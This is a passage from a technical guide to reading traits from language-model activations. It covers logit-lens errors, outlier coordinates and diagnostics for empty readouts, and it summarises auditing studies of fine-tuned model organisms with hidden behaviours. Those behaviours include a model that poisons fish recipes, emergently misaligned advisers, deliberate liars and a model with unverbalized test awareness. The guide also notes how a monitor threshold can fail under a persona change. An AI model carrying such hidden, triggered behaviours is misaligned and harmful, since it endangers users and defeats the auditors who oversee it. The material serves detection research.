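$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logits} \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|h\|}\, W_U\Big(g \odot \big[\delta - (\hat{h} \cdot \delta)\,\hat{h}\big]\Big)$$

This divides by the length of the activation, whereas the lens on $\delta$ divides by the length of $\delta$. It also removes the part of $\delta$ that points along the activation, because that part only changes the activation's length, which the normalisation cancels.

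If the activation has length 100 and the difference has length 1, applying the lens to the difference overstates its effect about a hundredfold. A token with a logit of 12 in the readout would gain only about 0.12 in the model, which raises its odds against an unaffected token by 13%. The difference between the averages of two random halves of a dataset is noise and contains no trait, but the lens also scales it up to the length of a full activation. The readout may then give high probabilities to a few tokens without showing that the original difference was tiny.

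The part of the difference that lies along the activation can also change how the lens ranks tokens. Suppose the unembedding rows for "river" and "praise" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), all normalisation gains are 1, the activation is (100, 0) and the difference is (0.8, 0.6). Leaving out the factor $\sqrt{d}$, the lens on the difference gives "river" 0.8 and "praise" 0.6. But adding the difference to the activation barely changes the score of "river" and raises that of "praise" by 0.006.

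Billa's explanation of steering assumes that the lens on $h + \delta$ approximately equals the lens on $h$ plus the lens on $\delta$. When $\delta$ is short, this approximation has the same scale error. Billa still found a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 between a steering vector's lens score for its target token and its steering effect. The scale error is compatible with this result because rank correlation depends only on order. But the scores can't be used to estimate how much a vector changes the output.

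Researchers can get a safer readout by applying the lens to $h + \delta$ and to $h$, subtracting the second result from the first, and averaging the difference over many real activations $h$. This requires no approximation of the normalisation. At earlier layers, it still doesn't account for the changes of coordinates that later layers make, so researchers may need to correct for those first.

Removing a direction also changes the activation's length. *Centered Ablation* (2026) gives the exact factor for removal just before the final normalisation, $\sqrt{1 - \kappa^2}$, where $\kappa$ is the cosine between the activation and the direction. With $\kappa = 0.6$ the factor is 0.8, so the normalisation makes what remains 25% larger. This rescaling can't change which token ranks first, but it changes the probabilities. A sharper readout after removing a direction is therefore not evidence that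 the direction had been suppressing something.

Normalisation in older models such as GPT-2 also subtracts the mean of the coordinates at the start and adds a learned bias $\beta$ at the end. The lens therefore adds the same vector, $W_U \beta$, to every readout. If this vector gives "the" 5 points and a flattery direction gives "praise" 3, "the" ranks above "praise" in the readout for flattery, and it probably outranks the relevant words for most other traits too. The bias cancels when researchers subtract one lens readout from another, but not when they apply the lens to a difference between activations. The offset in a tuned lens causes the same problem, even in models without this bias.

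Another possible error is applying the normalisation twice. At the last layer the lens should reproduce the model's own answers, but in Billa's experiments its accuracy dropped there in several models. For geography questions in a Qwen model it fell to 0.002, while a tuned lens scored 0.576. Billa attributes this drop to a normalisation mismatch. Some software returns the last activation after the final normalisation, which could cause such a mismatch because a lens that normalises it again also applies the gains again. Comparing the lens at the last layer with the model's output would reveal this mistake.

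### Outlier coordinates and the first token

Some coordinates of the residual stream have far larger values than the rest, and they can dominate any comparison between activations. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is always 100, and the others vary independently around zero with a variance of 1. Two unrelated activations then have a dot product of about 10,000 and a squared length of about 14,095 each, so

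$$\cos \approx \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000 + 4{,}095} \approx 0.71$$

The activations look very similar because they share an outlier coordinate that never changes. Subtracting the average activation removes this coordinate's effect here, but it wouldn't if the outlier varied. With a standard deviation of 20, the coordinate would have a variance of 400, and PCA would pick out that coordinate instead of a trait that contributes a variance of 2 or 3. A difference in means with 100 examples per group would have a standard error of about $20\sqrt{2/100} \approx 2.8$ in that coordinate, almost as large as the trait difference of 3 in the earlier examples.

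The most extreme values, known as massive activations, often sit on a few tokens, especially the first. How extreme they are varies a lot between models. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) measures outliers and the share of the variance across positions that comes from the top 5% of positions:

| Model | Largest outlier | Variance in the top 5% of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.5 | 14.2% |
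| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.1 | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 412.8 | 68.4% |

The paper attributes the difference to Mistral's sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to tokens within a limited distance before it. Only one of the three models uses this kind of attention, so its effect is hard to separate from Mistral's other differences. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer models need to be measured separately.

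The first token is a poor place to look for a trait even without outliers. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its activation is the same in every text that begins with the same token. In chat models the first token is usually a fixed marker, so its activation contains no information about the conversation.

Including the first token in an average can still distort the result. Suppose one coordinate is 412.8 on the first token and close to zero on all others. Its average is then about 4.1 over a 100-token prompt and about 8.3 over a 50-token prompt. If one group has 100-token prompts and the other has 50-token prompts, the difference in means gets a component of about 4 that reflects only length. Leaving out the first few tokens, as Hollowell did for emotions, prevents this. Averaging over the response avoids the first token of the prompt, but it can still include outliers on punctuation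 or formatting.

Activations tend to grow with depth, as the figures from Cintas and colleagues suggest, because each layer adds to the same running vector. Raw distances and steering strengths are therefore not comparable between layers. A vector of length 10 is a 10% change to an activation of length 100 but a 1% change to one of length 1,000. For this reason, Wang and colleagues scale each steering vector to a fixed fraction of the activation's length. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale theirs relative to the average activation length at the layer they steer, because the scale of the activations also changed substantially during training.

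### When to standardise

Standardising means subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates merely because its values are large. It is most useful before PCA, cosine comparisons or any method that assigns an activation to the nearest group average. Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the nearest group average identified the right emotion out of five only 24% to 40% of the time on raw activations, where chance is 20%. After whitening, accuracy exceeded 90%. The raw activations already contained the emotions, but one or two dominant components had obscured them.

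The same correction made little difference to steering. Wang and colleagues normally removed the two leading principal components from their emotion directions. Steering with these directions raised the probability of joy by 0.549, compared with 0.573 for directions made from plain group averages. A component that ruins a comparison of distances may have little effect on the model's later layers.

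Standardising enlarges coordinates that barely vary, including ones that contain only noise, and shrinks a trait that lies along an outlier coordinate. It also changes angles. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but dividing the first coordinate by 10 turns them into (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), which have a cosine of −0.98. Two unrelated traits could therefore look like opposites, so cosines from standardised activations are not comparable with cosines from raw ones.

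A direction computed from standardised activations must be converted back to the original units before steering or a lens readout, because the model's layers work in those units. For a difference in means, the conversion multiplies each coordinate by its standard deviation. Probe weights instead have to be divided by the standard deviations to produce the same scores on raw activations, up to an additive constant.

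## What if the trait is active only in some contexts?

Choosing the best layer and token position doesn't help if the trait was inactive when the researcher recorded the activations. A model's weights stay the same across prompts, but its activations also depend on the prompt, so a trait can be present in the weights but absent from every activation in a dataset.

A single unit in a feed-forward layer is enough to produce this. Suppose fine-tuning creates a unit that adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream, and $v$ makes the model slip poison into its answer. The unit adds $v$ with strength

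$$\max(0,\; f + r - 1)$$

where $f$ is 1 if the prompt is about fish, $r$ is 1 if it asks for a recipe, and both are otherwise 0. The strength is 1 for a fish recipe and 0 for a bread recipe or a fishing story. On prompts that don't ask for fish recipes, the fine-tuned model has exactly the same activations as the original, so no readout of those activations can find $v$. An empty result is then correct, but it doesn't mean that the model is harmless.

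Recording more prompts at random is an inefficient remedy. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers the trait, a sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of containing one. Even if it does, a single triggering prompt moves the average by only 1/500 of the trait's effect.

All the same, the strongest success of simple methods on fine-tuned models comes from text that has nothing to do with the training.

### Traces on unrelated text

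*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they were trained from, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, and had become misaligned on other subjects too (emergent misalignment). Six played a game in which they hint at a secret word. The last had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

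Their method, the activation difference lens, has four steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text.
2. Record the activations of the first five tokens at the middle layer.
3. Subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences separately for each position $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{orig}}_j(x_i)\right]$$

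4. Interpret the five average differences with the logit lens, with Patchscope and by steering.

The opening tokens can be informative because the method compares two models on the same text, and their activations can differ even at the first token.

Patchscope, introduced in 2024, turns a vector into words by letting the model process it. The prompt contains a few words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and ends in a question mark. The researcher replaces the activation at the question mark with the vector, and the remaining layers run as usual. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to output a token that matches the vector. Running these layers avoids the logit lens's problem with coordinates without estimating a map to the last layer.

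The disadvantage is that the output depends on the words in the prompt and on the scale of the inserted vector. Minder and colleagues used three sets of words and kept only tokens that ranked high with all of them. They also tried 30 scales and had a language model pick the one with the most coherent list of tokens. Picking the best of 30 lists could make noise look meaningful. But average activations from either model gave far fewer relevant tokens than the differences between the two models' activations, so the procedure doesn't find the training topic in just any vector.

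With Patchscope, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the best of the five positions were relevant to the training data, depending on the organism type and the model. For the organism that gives risky financial advice, the list included "stocks", "options" and "investments". For the cat lover, "cat" came fifth, behind tokens such as an arrow and a line break. The logit lens showed the same pattern less clearly. Another language model, given the training objective, judged which tokens were relevant. It marked more tokens as relevant than two alternative judges did, but the gap between the differences and the ordinary activations appeared with all three.

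Steering gave similar evidence. When the researchers added the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations on unrelated chat prompts, the model produced text that resembled its training data.

Minder and colleagues then gave the results from all three tools to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each organism had learned. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. To score 2, the agent usually had to identify the broad objective, and to score 4 or 5 it had to give specific details.

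| Agent's information | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readouts and steered text | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Readouts and steered text | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The readouts more than doubled the agent's success at naming the broad objective, even with a tenth as many prompts. A weaker agent succeeded on 97% of the organisms with the readouts and five prompts, but on only 12% by chat with 50 prompts. Most of the useful information therefore came from the readouts rather than from the agent's skill at asking questions.

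The agent could earn a grade of 2 on a false-fact organism by identifying the core topic. On a misaligned organism, it could earn the same grade by naming the subject of the training data or noticing that the advice was bad. The words "stocks" and "options" identify the subject, but not the model's tendency to recommend reckless investments. From the readouts and steered text alone, the agent reliably detected misaligned training data or unusual behaviour in three of the six misaligned organisms. There is therefore better evidence that the method can identify what a model was trained on than that it can identify the model's disposition.

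### Why the traces are so easy to read

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its training loss by adding nearly the same vector everywhere to make baking text more likely. No training example penalises this, so the model can add the vector even on unrelated web text.

They tested this explanation by replacing one component of the fine-tuned model's activations with the corresponding component from the original model:

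$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{orig}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies along the average difference. If the fine-tuned model relies on a constant shift, this replacement should make it worse at predicting its training data and better at predicting ordinary text. All three models got worse on their training data, and the Qwen and Llama models got better on ordinary text. The Gemma model got slightly worse on ordinary text, but control directions made it worse by about the same amount. These results support the overfitting explanation well in two of the three models.

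It also predicts that more varied training data should weaken the traces. The researchers added ordinary web text to the 40,000 documents about a false fact, and even 4,000 extra samples reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both kinds of text, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. In the Llama model, the traces fell to the baseline at 4,000 samples, but the model also absorbed the false facts less well, so an empty readout there partly reflects a weaker trait. The other two models lost much less of what they had learned.

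The separation between trace and behaviour is clearer for emergent misalignment. When Minder and colleagues retrained these organisms with unrelated chat data mixed in, the traces became weaker, although the agent still did better with them than with chat alone. The models remained misaligned, and how misaligned they were depended much more on the kind of bad advice in the training data than on the mixing. The same behaviour can therefore leave a stronger or weaker trace, depending on what else was in the training data.

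The researchers compared the base and chat versions of three models and found no clear trace of ordinary chat training in the steered text or in most of the token lists. The exception was a set of seven Chinese phrases, with meanings such as "on the basis of", at one position in a small Qwen model. Chat training changes a model's behaviour greatly, so the lack of a clear trace can't mean that nothing changed. But chat training has no single topic, and the judge had only a generic description of it, so it was unclear which words would have counted as a success.

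Three vision-language models trained on biomedical, food or satellite images fell in between. Their traces were faint, but in some cases the agent could still identify the objective without sending any prompts.

A high success rate on narrowly trained model organisms may therefore overstate how well a readout works on ordinary models. Minder and colleagues also compared five false-fact organisms in each of two model families with the *base* models, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent did about as well as before. The short, narrow fine-tune had left a more readable trace than all of the chat training. They recommend mixing as much unrelated data into a model organism's training as possible without losing the intended behaviour. Passing a test on such organisms is stronger evidence for a readout than passing only on narrowly trained ones.

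### A model that poisons only fish recipes

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-14B on recipes. About 30% were fish or seafood recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes for other dishes. The model learned to give dangerous advice more generally, but only when the prompt touched on the sea.

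They computed two differences between the fine-tuned model and the original, both at the last token of the prompt. The neutral trace uses general instructions $N$, and the task trace uses prompts $T$ from the fine-tuning data:

$$\Delta_N = \bar h^{\text{ft}}(N) - \bar h^{\text{orig}}(N), \qquad \Delta_T = \bar h^{\text{ft}}(T) - \bar h^{\text{orig}}(T)$$

In the logit lens readout at layer 32, ten of the top 100 tokens for the task trace matched a list of words related to the behaviour, compared with none for the neutral trace.

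The task trace is a positive control for the neutral one because it uses the same model, layer, lens and word list, and only the prompts differ. On its own, the neutral trace's empty list could mean that layer 32 uses the wrong coordinates, that the word list was badly chosen, or that the behaviour can't be expressed in single tokens. The ten matches in the task trace make these explanations less likely. The most plausible remaining explanation is that the behaviour was largely inactive on the neutral prompts.

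The control has limits. The word list includes "fish", "recipe" and "ingredient" as well as "poison" and "toxic", so the ten matches could partly reflect a stronger focus on cooking, which isn't harmful. The result rules out a signal in the neutral trace as prominent as the one in the task trace, but a weaker signal could be masked by a stronger shared component, since the neutral trace's top tokens were ordinary openings of a reply, such as "Here" and "Sure".

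Kutsyk and Zieliński made the same comparison for two other models. One had learned to answer questions about numbers with old German city names such as Danzig, and began bringing up German nationalism unprompted. The other had learned to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, and lied more widely under certain system prompts. The researchers also added each model's neutral trace to its activations while asking it 12 questions about its own behaviour, and counted how many questions produced at least one correct description.

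| Behaviour | Related words in the neutral trace | Other evidence from the top tokens | Change in questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old German city names | 12 | "Germany", "Deutschland" | +3 |
| Poisoned fish recipes | 0 | "Here", "Sure" | −7 |
| Obvious lies | 0 | "Certainly", "Interesting" | −1 |

The German behaviour was active even on neutral prompts. The count of 12 is probably inflated, because the researchers extended the word lists after seeing which languages dominated the top tokens. The list for this model contains "hallo" and "GmbH" (a German type of company), which both appear near the top of its readout. But "Germany" and "Deutschland" would belong on any reasonable list. As with the financial organism, these words name the subject but not the nationalism. The steering results point the same way, although the difference is small, at three questions out of 12.

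The lying model is harder to interpret because lying has no topic, and the ten fish words show only that the lens can detect a behaviour that has one. The lying model's empty neutral trace is therefore weaker evidence that the trait is inactive, unless words related to lying clearly appear in its task trace.

The overfitting explanation fits only some of these results. Every training example for the German model had a German answer, so a constant push towards German helped on all of them. A constant push towards poison would have hurt on the 70% of recipes that were safe. But "recipe" was also on the word list, and it didn't appear in the neutral trace even though every example was a recipe. The lying model, too, was trained only on lies. One possible reason is the token position. Kutsyk and Zieliński read the last token of a chat prompt, just before the model starts its reply, whereas Minder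 and colleagues read the opening tokens of web text at the middle layer. Applying the activation difference lens to the fish model would help show whether its trait is inactive on neutral text or active at other tokens.

Whether a trait is triggered also depends on the model. When Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a Gemma model on the same lies, it misbehaved more often even without a special system prompt.

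### Which comparison can reveal which trait

A researcher who knows the training data might compare task prompts with neutral prompts inside the fine-tuned model. This works for a triggered trait but cancels one that is always active. Suppose a trait adds 3 along some direction whenever it is active:

| Comparison | Triggered trait | Always active trait |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned minus original, neutral prompts | 0 | 3 |
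| Fine-tuned minus original, task prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Task minus neutral prompts, fine-tuned model | 3 | 0 |

Kutsyk and Zieliński ran into this problem with the German model. Their usual behaviour direction is the last comparison in the table, and they show that it can be written as

$$\bar h^{\text{ft}}(T) - \bar h^{\text{ft}}(N) = \left[\bar h^{\text{ft}}(T) - \bar h^{\text{orig}}(N)\right] - \Delta_N$$

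If the neutral trace $\Delta_N$ contains the trait, the subtraction removes part of it. For the German model they therefore used the expression in brackets, which takes its neutral baseline from the original model. Both versions also include the difference in subject between task prompts and neutral prompts. Comparing the two models on the same task prompts avoids this confound, but it requires prompts that activate the trait.

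### Getting a model to report its behaviour

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could try to get the model to describe its own behaviour. One way is to use an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights, which another group published in 2026. Researchers train a single adapter on many model organisms with known behaviours, then attach it to a new model and ask the model how it behaves.

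Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model they audit. They train it on general questions, such as whether the model's replies are unusual in any way, and fill in the start of a "yes" answer. The training rewards activations that point partly along the behaviour direction, up to a cosine of 0.2. A further term keeps the model describing the behaviour in English instead of performing it.

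They tested both methods on seven hidden behaviours and one model with no hidden behaviour. They asked each model 100 questions, sampled five answers to each, and counted a question as a success if at least one answer described the target behaviour. The model-specific adapter succeeded on an average of 66% of questions, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. The introspection adapter's scores ranged from 100% on a model that inserts French phrases into its replies to 0% on one that switches entirely to French after a rare marker. It scored 37% on the fish model, 33% on the German model and 8% on the lying model. The model-specific adapter's lowest score was 13%, on the German model.

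Wrong answers are a serious problem for both adapters. A judge model classified 59% of the introspection adapter's answers as invented behaviours, and 29% of the model-specific adapter's. On two behaviours that the introspection adapter missed, at least 99% of its answers were inventions. Independent raters confirmed that it invented behaviours more often than the model-specific adapter, but 1.3 to 1.7 times as often rather than twice. Both adapters also often invented the trigger when they identified the behaviour correctly. The model-specific training teaches the model to say that something is unusual, so such a report alone is weak evidence that anything unusual is there.

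The comparison isn't quite even, because the model-specific adapter needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have, and all of these scores come from the paper that introduces the adapter. The adapter's results also depend on when its training stops. On the model that switches to French, the best checkpoint gave correct English reports on 89% of questions, while a second run, stopped at a fixed step, did so on 53%.

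An auditor with the data could just read it, so the adapter is useful only if it reveals what the model learned. An experiment by Kutsyk and Zieliński suggests that it does. They trained adapters for five checkpoints of the French-switching model. The adapters' success rate was at most 8% at the two checkpoints where the model rarely or never switched to French on cue, and rose above 50% once the model did so reliably. The data was the same throughout, so the adapters' reports can't have come from the data alone.

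Simply adding the behaviour direction to the activations didn't work nearly as well. At the best setting, the model described the habit correctly on 8% of questions, and strong steering made it answer in French instead.

### The same trait under different personas

A trait can also be active in several contexts but lie along a different direction in each. Most trait directions are computed from only one kind of context. Lu and colleagues, for example, computed directions for 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic", using contrasting system prompts like those of the persona-vectors method. They kept only traits for which the prompts changed the replies enough. This ensures that the trait is active in the recorded activations, but its direction may still change when the model takes on another persona.

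*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) recomputes trait directions while the model plays different personas and finds that the directions, such as the one for assertiveness, depend on the persona. The changes are consistent across traits and personas, and they correspond to differences in how well steering and probes work. A direction computed from the default assistant may therefore become less reliable as the model moves away from that persona, which is when an auditor most needs it.

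Gilg and colleagues' preference direction seems to contradict this, because it predicted and steered choices under several personas. For every pair among seven personas, they trained a probe on one and applied it to the other. Every probe predicted the other persona's preferences better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would suggest. They found similar transfer in Llama-3.1-8B models fine-tuned to have personas, so it isn't limited to role-play prompts.

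It is less clear how much the personas share. In one version of their abstract, Gilg and colleagues describe the representation as "largely shared across personas". Their fuller paper claims only that some preference information transfers, and it reports that each probe is biased towards the persona it was trained on. The weaker claim fits the numbers better, since the assistant's probe accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's preferences.

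The two findings could both be right if they concern different kinds of quantity. A preference direction may represent how good an option is *for the current persona*. Switching personas would then change an option's position along the direction, but not the direction itself. Gilg and colleagues compared harmful and harmless answers on the same topics. Under the default assistant, the harmful ones scored 4.52 lower on the preference direction, but under the evil persona they scored 1.15 higher. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model gave the harmful ones lower scores in both cases, so the reversal probably doesn't come from the text alone. Assertiveness may have no scale shared across personas, since a demanding villain and a confident teacher could be assertive in different ways.

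The findings could also describe the same partial overlap, with one researcher reporting that the representation changed and another that it transferred. Suppose replies with and without the trait are 3 apart along each persona's own direction, with noise of standard deviation 1, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.6. The directions are 53° apart, which is a substantial change. But the assistant's direction still separates the other persona's replies by $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ and can classify 82% of them correctly, compared with 93% for that persona's own direction.

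In practice, the threshold may fail before the direction does. If the new persona also raises every score by 2, a threshold set halfway between the two groups of assistant replies would flag about 86% of the new persona's replies *without* the trait. The AUROC would stay the same, because a constant shift doesn't change how the replies rank. A monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed score would be nearly useless, even though the direction still contains most of the information.

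Researchers could test which explanation is right by computing assertiveness and preference directions in the same model, with the same personas and method. They would also need to compute each direction twice under one persona, from separate examples, because two noisy estimates of the same direction can differ a lot. A difference between personas shows that the persona changed the representation only if it clearly exceeds this noise.

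## How can a researcher find out why a readout came back empty?

A readout can come back empty because the trait was inactive, the direction is mostly noise, the layer uses different coordinates from the readout, the word list is poor, or the model doesn't have the trait. Seven checks, ordered roughly from least to most work, can separate most of these explanations. The later checks are hard to interpret without the results of the earlier ones.

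1. Confirm the behaviour on the prompts that produced the activations.
2. Plant a known signal and find the weakest one the readout detects.
3. Compute the direction separately from two halves of the data.
4. Train a probe with labels and test it on new prompts.
5. Repeat the readout at other layers and positions, with and without centring.
6. Try a stronger reader.
7. Steer with the direction, or remove it.

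Suppose a developer has trained a model to flatter. The model has 32 layers, activations with 4,096 coordinates and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. A researcher gives it 400 prompts in which users share their work, and records the layer 16 activation at the last token of each prompt. The researcher then computes a direction by taking the average activation for prompts that led to flattering replies and subtracting the average for those that led to plain ones. The logit lens returns 20 tokens for this direction, none of them related to praise. As in earlier examples, the noise has a variance of 1 in every coordinate and the trait moves the average by 3. For simplicity, every token vector has length one, and a token's score is its dot product with the direction.

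### Checking the recordings

A judge who doesn't know which model wrote which reply finds flattery in 200 of the model's 400 replies and in only 20 of the original model's, so the trait is active on these prompts. If the model had flattered only 8 times, the noise in the direction would have a length of about 23, nearly eight times that of the trait difference. The researcher would then need to improve the prompts rather than the readout.

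Sampling several replies per prompt shows how reliable the labels are. Suppose the model flatters 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 10% of the time on the rest. If each prompt were labelled from a single reply, a readout that separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.90, because some labels would go against the model's usual behaviour on that prompt.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its reply whenever it takes a prompt for a test, which provides an unusually clear label. Whether the sign appeared changed little between repeated samples, so the paper used one reply per prompt.

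Some studies deliberately record activations on prompts where the behaviour doesn't show. *The Model Organism Lottery* trained small models to have quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military contexts. On prompts without the trigger, the models showed their quirk 0.14% of the time on average. An empty readout on such prompts therefore doesn't show that the same readout would fail on prompts that contain the trigger.

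### Planting a signal

To measure the readout's detection limit, the researcher assigns the 400 activations to two groups at random, so that no real difference remains. She adds the token vector for "praise", multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to every activation in one group and runs the whole readout again. With 200 activations per group, the noise in each token's score has a standard deviation of

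$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{200} + \tfrac{1}{200}} = 0.1$$

With 128,000 tokens, about 20 unrelated ones will score above 0.36 by chance. Treating the token scores as independent gives these results:

| Added strength | Typical rank of "praise" | Chance that it reaches the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 92% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 66% |
| 0.3 | about 170 | 27% |
| 0.2 | about 2,900 | 5% |

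The detection limit is around 0.5, and flattery moves the activations by 3. If that shift lay along the vector for "praise", the word would have appeared in the logit lens list, so noise alone can't explain why the list is empty.

This control plants a signal already in the lens's own coordinates, so it can't test whether those coordinates suit signals the model computes itself. To test that, the researcher can instruct the original model to praise the user and apply the lens to the difference between its activations with and without the instruction. The researcher can weaken the signal by giving the instruction on only half or a quarter of the prompts. In the similar fish-recipe control, prompts that triggered the behaviour showed that the lens could detect related words. If "praise" appears, the lens can read at least one representation of it at that layer, although the word may only reflect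 the text of the instruction.

A researcher can also compare the lens's output at the last layer with the model's actual output. A mismatch can mean that normalisation was applied twice. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the two outputs matched more than 99% of the time.

### Comparing two halves

The researcher next splits the prompts at random into two halves and computes a direction from each. With 100 examples per group in each half, the squared noise is about 82 and the squared trait difference is 9, so the expected cosine between the two directions is

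$$c \approx \frac{9}{9 + 82} \approx 0.10$$

The direction from all the data is better than either half. Its cosine with the direction that unlimited data of the same kind would give follows from $c$:

$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{2c}{1 + c} \approx 0.18, \qquad \cos \approx 0.42$$

So about 82% of the squared length of the full direction is noise. It still ranks new prompts with an AUROC of about 0.82.

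A cosine of 0.10 is low, but it isn't necessarily chance. If the noise is equal in all 4,096 coordinates, two unrelated noise vectors have a typical cosine of only 0.016. With the uneven variance of real activations, the typical chance cosine is instead

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each group. If the variance were spread evenly over just 50 directions, this would be 0.14, and a cosine of 0.10 would mean nothing. The researcher can measure the chance level directly by shuffling the labels and repeating the split many times. All replies to the same prompt should stay in the same half, or the halves will agree partly because they share prompts.

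High agreement between random halves of the data rules out noise but not a confound, which both halves would share. Splitting the data by topic or source is a better test for confounds. If random halves agree but halves from different topics don't, the direction may depend on the topic, or the trait may lie along different directions in different contexts.

### Using a probe as a ceiling

A probe trained with labels estimates how much a linear readout could have found. Suppose that in the flattery example the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on prompts it wasn't trained on, slightly better than the difference in means, while probes trained on shuffled labels average 0.50 and a classifier given only the words of the prompts reaches 0.65. Some prompts then invite flattery, but the activations also contain information that the classifier can't get from the words. Billa notes that the logit lens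 avoids the concern about what the probe itself learns, because the lens uses the model's fixed unembedding.

Comparing a direction's score with how well the prompt's words alone predict the marker can change the conclusion. In one benchmark in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. One of the directions tested there scored 0.931, which is no evidence that it detects awareness of a test, since the first word alone scored higher.

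Across four benchmarks, the best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.661, and the best of 22 Jacobian lens readouts had 0.717. The paper concludes that none of its methods reliably detects the model's awareness of being tested. However, the researchers fitted every method on the original model so that the marker's meaning couldn't influence the results. They therefore had no probe trained on the marker itself to show how high a score was possible. Without one, a low score could mean that the readout failed, or that the model hadn't yet taken the prompt for a test when the researchers recorded the activation.

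If the ceiling is close to chance, there was little linear signal for the lens to detect at that layer and token. The researcher should also test the probe on a planted signal, since 400 examples may be too few to train it.

### The cost of searching many settings

Next, the researcher can repeat the readout in other settings, because the setting can heavily affect the result. On real user conversations, the best probe for the marker scored 0.794 just before the model began reasoning and 0.640 at the start of the reasoning.

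Centring activations by subtracting the same vector from both groups doesn't change their difference in means, because that vector cancels. If the result changes, the code probably subtracted each group's own average. Centring matters for PCA, cosines and a lens applied to single activations, but it can also make vectors point in opposite directions when the originals didn't.

With 32 layers and 3 positions there are 96 settings. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-positive rate, the probability of at least one false positive is

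$$1 - 0.95^{96} \approx 0.993$$

and the expected number is almost five. Requiring each test to pass at 5%/96, or about 0.05%, fixes this but is too strict when neighbouring layers give nearly the same result. A permutation test on the maximum accounts for the overlap:

1. Run all 96 settings and record the best score, $T$.
2. Shuffle the labels and run all 96 again, including every choice made along the way, such as whether to centre.
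3. Record the best score from the shuffled data, and repeat $B$ times.
4. Calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled maxima} \ge T}{B + 1}$$

For 200 flattering and 200 plain examples, an uninformative readout has an AUROC with a standard deviation of about 0.029. The threshold for a significant result at the 5% level depends on how much the researcher searched:

| Search | AUROC needed |
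|---|---|
| One setting, chosen in advance | 0.55 |
| Best of 96, equivalent to 10 independent tests | 0.57 |
| Best of 96, all independent | 0.59 |

A best score of 0.58 would look convincing alone but could easily come from searching 96 unrelated settings. The probe's 0.85 clears every threshold.

The shuffling has to match the experiment's design. For contrast pairs, the researcher swaps the labels within each pair. When comparing one fine-tuned model with the original, shuffling their activations tests only whether the two models differ, which they would after any fine-tuning. To attribute the difference to flattery, the researcher needs several matched fine-tuned models that lack the trait.

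*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports the best result over two layers for one tool and over three for the logit lens. The maximum of three noisy scores is higher on average than a single score, so even in a search this small, the chance level should also be a maximum over the same number of layers.

### Judging a list of words

Tokens are easy to overinterpret. A reader who already suspects flattery could see "great", "warm" and "client" as relevant. The researcher should therefore write a list of words related to the trait before looking at the output, along with a control list of equally common words, and use both lists to check the output from random directions as well.

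The random directions should have the same length as the real one and vary in the same way as the activations. A direction drawn uniformly from all 4,096 dimensions contains little of the few components that dominate real activations, so it is too weak a comparison. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the difference in means gives directions that do contain these components, and the researcher can rescale them to the right length. If none of 99 such directions matches as many words as the real one, the p-value is 1/100.

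In the flattery example, suppose the trait direction has a cosine of 0.05 with each of 50 relevant words, like the deference direction in the earlier example. Each word then gains 0.15, which is well below the detection limit. About 11,000 unrelated tokens score higher, and about 90 still would with unlimited data. But the average over the 50 words is also 0.15, far above the 0.014 by which that average typically differs from zero for directions from shuffled labels.

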